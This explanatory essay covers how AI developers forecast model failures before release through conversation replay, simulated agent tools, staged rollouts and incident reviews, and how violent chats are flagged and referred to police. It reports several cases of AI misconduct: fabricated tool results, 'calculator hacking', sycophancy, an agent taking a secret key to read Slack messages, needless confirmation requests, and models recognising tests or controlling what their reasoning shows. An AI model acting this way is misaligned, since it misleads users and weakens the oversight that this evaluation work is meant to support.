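Red-teamers choose questions that are likely to make a system fail, so their results can't show how often a new model will fail with ordinary users. A company that is about to replace its model can get a better idea by replaying conversations it has already recorded. In replay, the company gives the new model the opening of each conversation and examines its reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports the most thorough test of replay and calls its version deployment simulation.

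### How the simulation works

The full method appears in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
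3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Suppose that in one of the online shop's recorded conversations, a customer said a lamp arrived broken and the old assistant asked for a photo. In the replay, the new model reads the customer's message and writes its own reply, which might promise a refund straight away. The replay stops there because the customer never answered that reply. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but its estimates didn't improve meaningfully.

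Even frozen graders make mistakes, so both the forecast and the "real" rate are rates of flagged replies.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, of which 11 concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm, and 9 concerned misconduct by the model, such as inventing search results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

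### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method uses "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the last one did, the company expects more failures after release. The researchers compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with seven for the older method.

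Three of the older method's six misses were on extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the method predicted no change each time. The simulation's one miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

Before a release, a company doesn't know which changes will be large, so it can't consider only those. Across all 27 cases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20, and the older method did so in 16.

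For the rates themselves, the researchers measured error as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real}}, \frac{\text{real}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A forecast of 5 or 20 for a real rate of 10 therefore has an error of 2. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

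| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

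The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of false claims about tools tripled, and OpenAI could have known this before release. The last row shows the worst result, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

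Someone who simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have done about as well overall. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a statistical test found no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast $p$ against $K$ failures in $N$ real replies using

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

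where lower is better. This score gives common failures much more influence than rare ones. The large gain on false claims about tools almost exactly cancelled the large loss on fabricated facts, and leaving out fabricated facts alone would have put the simulation ahead. The overall result is therefore fragile in both directions. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 categories. Where they changed less, it came closer in only 3 of 9.

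The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence a little. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4, but they did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates. Later corrections to the comparison figures made both alternatives look stronger, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating the remaining advantage over challenging prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

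### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two, the researchers went back after the release and ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. If $r(X \to Y)$ is the failure rate when model $X$ answers openings recorded with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ is the real rate, then

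$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}$$

The left side is the error in the forecast. The first factor on the right compares the real product with a simulation of the same conversations, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The second factor measures the effect of starting from older conversations. The two can cancel out. If the simulation made a failure look one-third as common as it really is, and the older conversations made it look three times as common, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

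The largest errors came mainly from unrealistic simulation. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The simulation alone therefore made calculator hacking look at least eight times too rare. They suspect this happened mainly because the replays ran on different software from the live product, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected.

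The second factor may shrink if a company uses only its latest conversations. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks.

By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol it forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the rise didn't materially change the model's risk. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was 1.2, which suggests the simulation had become more realistic.

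The fifth step has been harder to keep up. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 conversations before it released GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare the resulting forecasts with real rates. The blind test on GPT-5.4 was therefore still the best evidence for the method when GPT-5.6 came out. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and software running until it has checked each set of forecasts.

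### Simulating the tools of an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return, and a single task may involve hundreds of tool calls. A developer can't let an untested model act on live systems, because the model might delete a real database. The developer often can't reconstruct those systems as they were during the original conversation either.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model invent the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

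- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call gets the same result as before, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model the real and simulated endings of each task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, nearly the 50% expected from guessing.

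OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company used this method in a release decision. OpenAI had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol finish the same 54,218 internal programming tasks, and a monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, even though its total was lower.

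Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would mean misconduct as part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such misconduct could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor catches every case.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer before release than after it. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as ordinary use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For standard tests, including programming problems, mathematics contests and tests for deception, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. The model's reasoning suggested that it identified these by obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The real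 conversations it misclassified came mostly from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 76% of tests designed to tempt a model into cheating.

In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a test before release, the new model instead continues text written by an older one, with simulated tools, and may notice something odd. In the GPT-6 Astra replay, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models produced the original traffic, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models. When a judge compared real and simulated endings,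 it mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but not perfect.

When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so test awareness is less likely to explain the improvement. However, this excludes only awareness that the models wrote down, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra for deception in artificial scenarios, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

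### New and rare failures

The audit in the third step is meant to find failures that nobody has thought to count. When the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The audit would therefore have caught this fault before release, but the researchers ran it afterwards, and the fault was fairly common.

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misconduct. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in that sample, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any failure that appeared at least ten times. If they are right, GPT-5.4 probably had no new failure more common than 1 in 35,000 replies, but the only evidence for their assumption is calculator hacking.

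OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The company could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and then weight the results, as in the sampling methods described earlier. But this works only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that could trigger the failure. If the online shop gives its new assistant the power to change delivery addresses, no recorded conversation will show how customers try to misuse that power.

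### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these chats, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

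The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts are accurate enough to help spot large problems, but not to reliably rank two models with similar failure rates.

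The collection of chats is a poor guide to how agents behave. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure linked to tools and longer tasks as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the forecasts were somewhat worse, especially for cases where a model hid its uncertainty. Outsiders may also reach the model through an API that lacks the real product's safeguards, which Sheahan and Carroll included in both sets of measurements.

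WildChat allows comparisons between companies' models, even though the companies don't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll collected 10,000 replies from each of 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. The researchers couldn't tell whether both methods measure some general quality of the models or Petri's scores depend mostly on ordinary faults. They also acknowledged that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

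### Shadow deployment and staged release

After a replay, a company can test the new model on live traffic in a shadow deployment. It sends a copy of each request to the new model and stores the reply, while the user sees only the old model's reply. Anthropic tested its newer weapons classifiers this way. Because the requests are current and the new model runs on the real servers under real load, a shadow deployment can expose faults that a replay on separate software would miss. However, the company has to run two models at once, and it still has to simulate the new model's tool calls so that, for example, a customer doesn't get the same refund twice.

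The next step is to release the new model in stages. The company might start with 1% of users, then move to 5%, 25% and everyone, stopping if its measurements get worse. It should assign whole accounts at random, so that each person stays with one model throughout a conversation. It also needs a random comparison group that keeps the old model over the same period. Last week's figures are a poor substitute because failure rates can vary a lot from week to week even when the model stays the same.

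If a 1% release produces $n$ replies in a day, then by the rule of three there is a 95% chance that they include a failure that occurs in about $3/n$ of replies.

| Replies a day, whole service | Replies in a 1% release | Rarest failure likely to appear in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (ChatGPT in mid-2025) | 25 million | 1 in 8.3 million |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 67 |

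Somebody also has to notice the failures. If graders examined 100,000 of ChatGPT's 25 million replies and found no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 33,000. A small business learns very little from releasing a model to 1% of its users for a day, so it needs a larger first group, a longer wait, or more testing before release.

Detecting that a known failure has become more common takes more data. If the comparison group has $a$ failures and an equally large new group has $b$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{a+b}$ from chance alone. If failures doubled from 27 to 54, the standard deviation would be 9. The increase of 27 would be three times that, and would be hard to dismiss as noise. For a failure that normally occurs once in 100,000 replies, each group would need about 2.7 million replies to produce those counts. If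 the new model handled 1% of replies, a service with a million replies a day would need 270 days to collect that many from it. ChatGPT would need less than three hours at the same share, if every reply could be checked accurately.

Some releases start with a chosen group instead of a random one. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so that they could fix security weaknesses before others could use the model to find them, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This may reduce the danger from a model that is good at hacking, but the first stage reveals little about how the model will treat teenagers or people in distress, who ask different questions from businesses.

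If the new version fails, the company can roll it back, which means returning users to the old one. To do this quickly, the company has to keep the old model, system prompt and settings ready to run, and it helps to decide beforehand which measurements will trigger a rollback. A rollback can't recover money that an agent has already refunded, and bad advice from the new model may remain in a conversation that the old model continues.

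### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI ran tests of this kind before updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but still released a faulty version. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its written tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Because OpenAI had no test for flattery, it had to weigh their unease against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

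The trial with users was badly suited to catching flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on such ratings, and it believes this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. If users like flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it, and a larger trial would have made the company more confident without exposing the problem.

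The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the release began.

OpenAI has since promised to add tests for flattery and to consider blocking a launch because of a model's personality, even if user trials look good. The 20 failures in its deployment simulation still don't include flattery in general, although they include two similar problems, reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence. A replay of the GPT-4o update would have caught its flattery only if the audit had included excessive praise as a fault.

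### Darth Vader in Fortnite, May 2025

Epic Games' fault came to light much faster. The AI Darth Vader went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 16 May, and by 8:30 a clip of it swearing was spreading on X, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). A streamer had sworn while asking the character what it ate, and it repeated the words to say that such vulgarity was beneath her. The reply was in a sense true to the character, so a grader checking whether Vader disapproved of swearing might have passed it, but a simple list of forbidden words applied to the finished text would have stopped it.

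Epic has not said what testing it did before release, so it is less clear than in OpenAI's case which warning sign it missed. The fault became known through public clips, but testers could have tried to get the character to repeat a rude word, since that is one of the first things many players will try.

Epic's fix, which it said came within 30 minutes, was narrow. PC Gamer reported another, more serious clip 40 minutes after the first. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reported that players also got the character to use homophobic slurs. Epic said one offensive reply was a response to a prompt about "carcinogens", and that it had changed the character so that it should not respond that way again. Each fix dealt with something players had already found. Epic could have switched the voice off while it tested the fixes against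 many variations, but players would have lost the feature on its first day.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

Anthropic's correction was the slowest of the three. The faults were in the servers and software that ran the models, and the models hadn't changed, so a replay on separate software would probably not have revealed any problem. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

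| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Error in a program that prepares code for Google's chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

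The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

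An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. To choose the next word, the software has to sort the possibilities by probability across several chips. Some calculations used more precise numbers than others, so the chips could rank different words as the most probable, and the software occasionally left out the most probable word. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a different error in a fast, approximate sorting method. Whether this error appeared depended on the number of requests in a batch and even on whether debugging tools were on.

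Anthropic releases changes to small "canary" groups first, but its tests did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints rose from early August, but the company at first couldn't distinguish the rise from the usual variation. It began a full investigation in late August because the complaints persisted and grew. Its privacy rules slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

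The first fault lasted 30 days before the fix began to go out. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), stated on 12 September that the company saw no ongoing issues. But the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, and customers using Claude through Amazon were still waiting after that. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Such tests can compare one group of servers with another to find a fault that affects only some of them.

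### A similar failure in 2026

Engineers again depended on users' reports to find the cause of the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026. Anthropic found that two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug that cleared the model's reasoning from its staff. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

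Separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly were another clue. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible. Each time the bug cleared the old reasoning, the system had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, which counted towards the user's limit. Software can count these repeats exactly, without a grader to judge the quality of answers. Comparing the counts before and after 26 March might have exposed the bug before anyone could show that the agent had become forgetful.

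Anthropic afterwards promised gradual releases with "soak periods", in which a change stays with a limited group for a set time before wider release. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour soak could not have revealed it. A longer soak might still have missed it unless engineers measured resumed sessions separately.

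## Human review of flagged conversations and referral to police

Rolling back a model doesn't remove a danger that comes from the user. If someone tells a chatbot about a plan to shoot a colleague, the chatbot can refuse to help, but the person may still carry it out. Companies have people decide whether the user is serious and whether to tell anyone, because software that flags a death threat often can't tell a real plan from a scene in a thriller.

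### From flag to decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. They include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and programs that compare files with known illegal material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged text, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the account's past behaviour.
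3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, gives it a low priority, finds a violation of the rules or passes the case on for closer review.
4. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.
5. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to investigators, who rate the risk against a fixed set of criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult ones.
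6. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Most cases end with the ban. OpenAI directs users who seem likely to harm only themselves to crisis lines and encourages them to seek help, and it may alert the parents of teenagers with linked accounts.

This description implies that a person looks at every flag. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated a week later, says only that staff "may review" flagged content. The weaker wording is more plausible, because at ChatGPT's volume even a tiny false alarm rate would produce thousands of false flags a day. Software handles some violations on its own. OpenAI's 2024 transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act describes a system that records each account's violations and automatically sends the user warnings.

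A user who thinks a ban is wrong can appeal by email or through the support site. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI restores the account, but it can't take back a report it has already given to the police.

Reviewers judge intent from text and account history. They can't hear the user's tone of voice, and they usually don't know whether the user owns a gun, has a history of violence or is writing a novel. Unlike a doctor or teacher who hears a threat, they can't ask the person what they meant.

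### Workload and delay

OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban. It doesn't say in either of its two descriptions how many reviewers it has, how long a flag waits or how long a reviewer spends on each case. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, suggests that delays are a serious problem. It describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

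A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose a team receives 1,000 flags a day and can read 900. After 30 days, 3,000 flags are waiting, and a team that read them in order would reach a new flag more than three days after it arrived. Teams therefore triage the queue, sorting it by urgency. Reviewers might then read the most alarming flags within an hour but never read the 100 lowest-ranked flags each day. Triage works only if the software ranks real threats highly. A flag on a user who plans an attack in calm, vague language could stay at the bottom of the queue.

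Users can also report content themselves, but they may not hear back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. It created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders, and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for EU users. OpenAI responded to one of the 20 reports. The sample is small, and staff may have read reports they didn't answer, but users who hear nothing have little reason to report again.

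### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured, and later reports gave the number as 27.

Over several days in June 2025, the shooter had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Some recommended it, but company leaders overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer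 it to the police.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. Its fullest account of what went wrong is a letter of 26 February from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The letter and the news reports show that three parts of the process did not all fail in the same way.

**Detection** worked on the account that OpenAI banned. The software found it about eight months before the attack, and people read the conversations.

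Staff did not refer the case to the police because they judged that it fell below the threshold for a referral. O'Leary writes that, from what staff could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Describing violence over several days was enough for a ban but not for a referral. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference, because staff had already read the text when they decided against a referral.

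OpenAI's **account linking** system, meant to spot banned users who return, failed to catch the shooter's other ChatGPT account. OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public. These systems typically compare details like email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and devices, so someone who changes enough of them can look like a new customer. O'Leary doesn't say when the shooter opened the other account or what she wrote there, so outsiders can't tell whether the software missed new warnings in it, which would be a detection failure as well.

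A ban can also leave a company with less information. After OpenAI closed the account, it could no longer see whether the conversations there became more specific. If a banned user returns unrecognised, reviewers will treat the user's next worrying message as the first.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had previously seized guns from the shooter because of mental health concerns, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*, and the weapons in the attack included one that investigators couldn't trace. A report from OpenAI might have led to another search or a medical assessment, or officers might only have filed it. But police knew about the earlier seizure and OpenAI had the conversations, and together these would have looked more serious than either did alone.

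### What OpenAI and Canada did next

Solomon called the failure to report "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. The ministers of public safety, justice, and identity and culture also joined the meeting.

Two days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. A user who writes, for example, "I'll shoot my manager on Friday with the gun in my car" would meet almost any standard. Under the looser criteria, OpenAI could also report a user who spends a week describing shootings in an office like their own and mentions having nothing left to lose.

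According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the banned account to police if it discovered it today, though this judgment is made with hindsight. The attack came about eight months after the conversations, and OpenAI's criteria still include the word "imminent", so OpenAI must now read that word flexibly to justify such a referral.

The letter says the work on the criteria took place "several months ago" but doesn't say whether OpenAI reread older cases under them. Unless staff reread those cases, a lower threshold helps only with newly flagged conversations. Staff can reread only the conversations that the company still has.

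At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It also promised to get better at finding repeat offenders, to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically, to direct users in distress to local services, and to work with the government on the referral criteria. The letter gives no deadlines for these commitments.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. The families may have to show both that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that a warning would have changed what happened. Either side could use the earlier seizure of guns to argue over whether a warning would have made a difference. Particle News also cites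 reports that staff had urged the company to notify police about other violent conversations and that leaders had not always done so.

### Two referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He recorded her hobbies and the places she often visited. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, which passed the information to police in Florida, according to the South Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The man pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic monitor.

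His lawyer said he didn't own any guns, so it is unclear how close he came to carrying out the plan. The decision to refer him was still easy because he had named a victim, a method and a deadline. He would probably have met the criteria that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet.

A case in Brazil is harder to judge. Police there arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

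If the lawyer is right, investigators lacked evidence they needed. A message such as "then I shoot the officers" could be part of a plan or a reply to a chatbot that had just asked what happens next in a story. OpenAI says its reviewers look at flagged messages in context, and the police need that context at least as much because they can detain someone.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

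On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or a little over two a day. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the announcement left out the countries and agencies involved, the number of threats against particular people, any arrests or charges, the figures for earlier quarters, and the number of users or conversations behind the total.

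Without those details, the figure could reflect very different situations. OpenAI may have reported 150 of 160 people who were planning violence, along with 50 who were harmless, or it may have reported five out of thousands who were planning violence, along with 195 who were harmless. A rise next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because more users, better detection or a lower threshold would each increase the count.

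As evidence that referrals work, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. He was released 54 days after his arrest, which puts the arrest at about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began.

Arrest figures would help but wouldn't be enough, because police may arrest someone who would never have acted, or calm a dangerous person down without an arrest. Other useful figures would be how many flags people read, how long each referral took, how many referrals the police considered unfounded, and how many users committed serious violence after OpenAI had flagged them and decided not to report them. The last figure is the closest available measure of missed cases and would include Tumbler Ridge.

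OpenAI already publishes regular counts of other contacts with the authorities. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, about 700 a day, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. So OpenAI now appears to contact the police about violence far more often than governments make emergency requests to it, although the two counts cover different periods.

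OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

More cases may soon end before anyone considers referring them to the police. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations fixated on violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may pause an account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also told parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

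### The duty to warn and the case against referral

The argument for reporting threats is older than chatbots. In 1969 a patient told a therapist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him, but they released him, and nobody warned Tarasoff. The patient later killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

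On this view, a company whose staff have read a credible threat can't ignore it. But the comparison with therapy is limited, because a therapist is legally required to have training and a licence, has met the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer has only a few pages of text from a stranger. The Tarasoff case also shows that telling the police may not be enough, although OpenAI will often be unable to warn a victim whom the user mentions only by first name.

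The first argument against referral is privacy. Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and a report to the police turns a private conversation into evidence. Trust is also hard to maintain when staff read chats for other reasons. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that leaked documents show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. That work is unrelated to preventing violence, but a worried user is unlikely to care which team is reading their chats.

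Mistakes can also do serious harm. An unexpected visit from armed officers is frightening, and it can turn violent if the person is in a mental health crisis. Someone may lose a job or custody of a child because of a false report. Somebody with access to another person's account could type threats to have police sent to that person's home.

How much evidence a company should require before reporting a user to police depends on how it weighs failing to report someone who goes on to kill against reporting someone who never would. If a police visit always prevented the killing, a company that considered one death as bad as 99 wrongful visits would report someone with a 1% chance of killing, although 99 of every 100 such people would never do it. People who agree on the facts of a case can therefore still disagree about whether to report it. Reviewers also can't accurately estimate a probability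 that small from a few pages of text.

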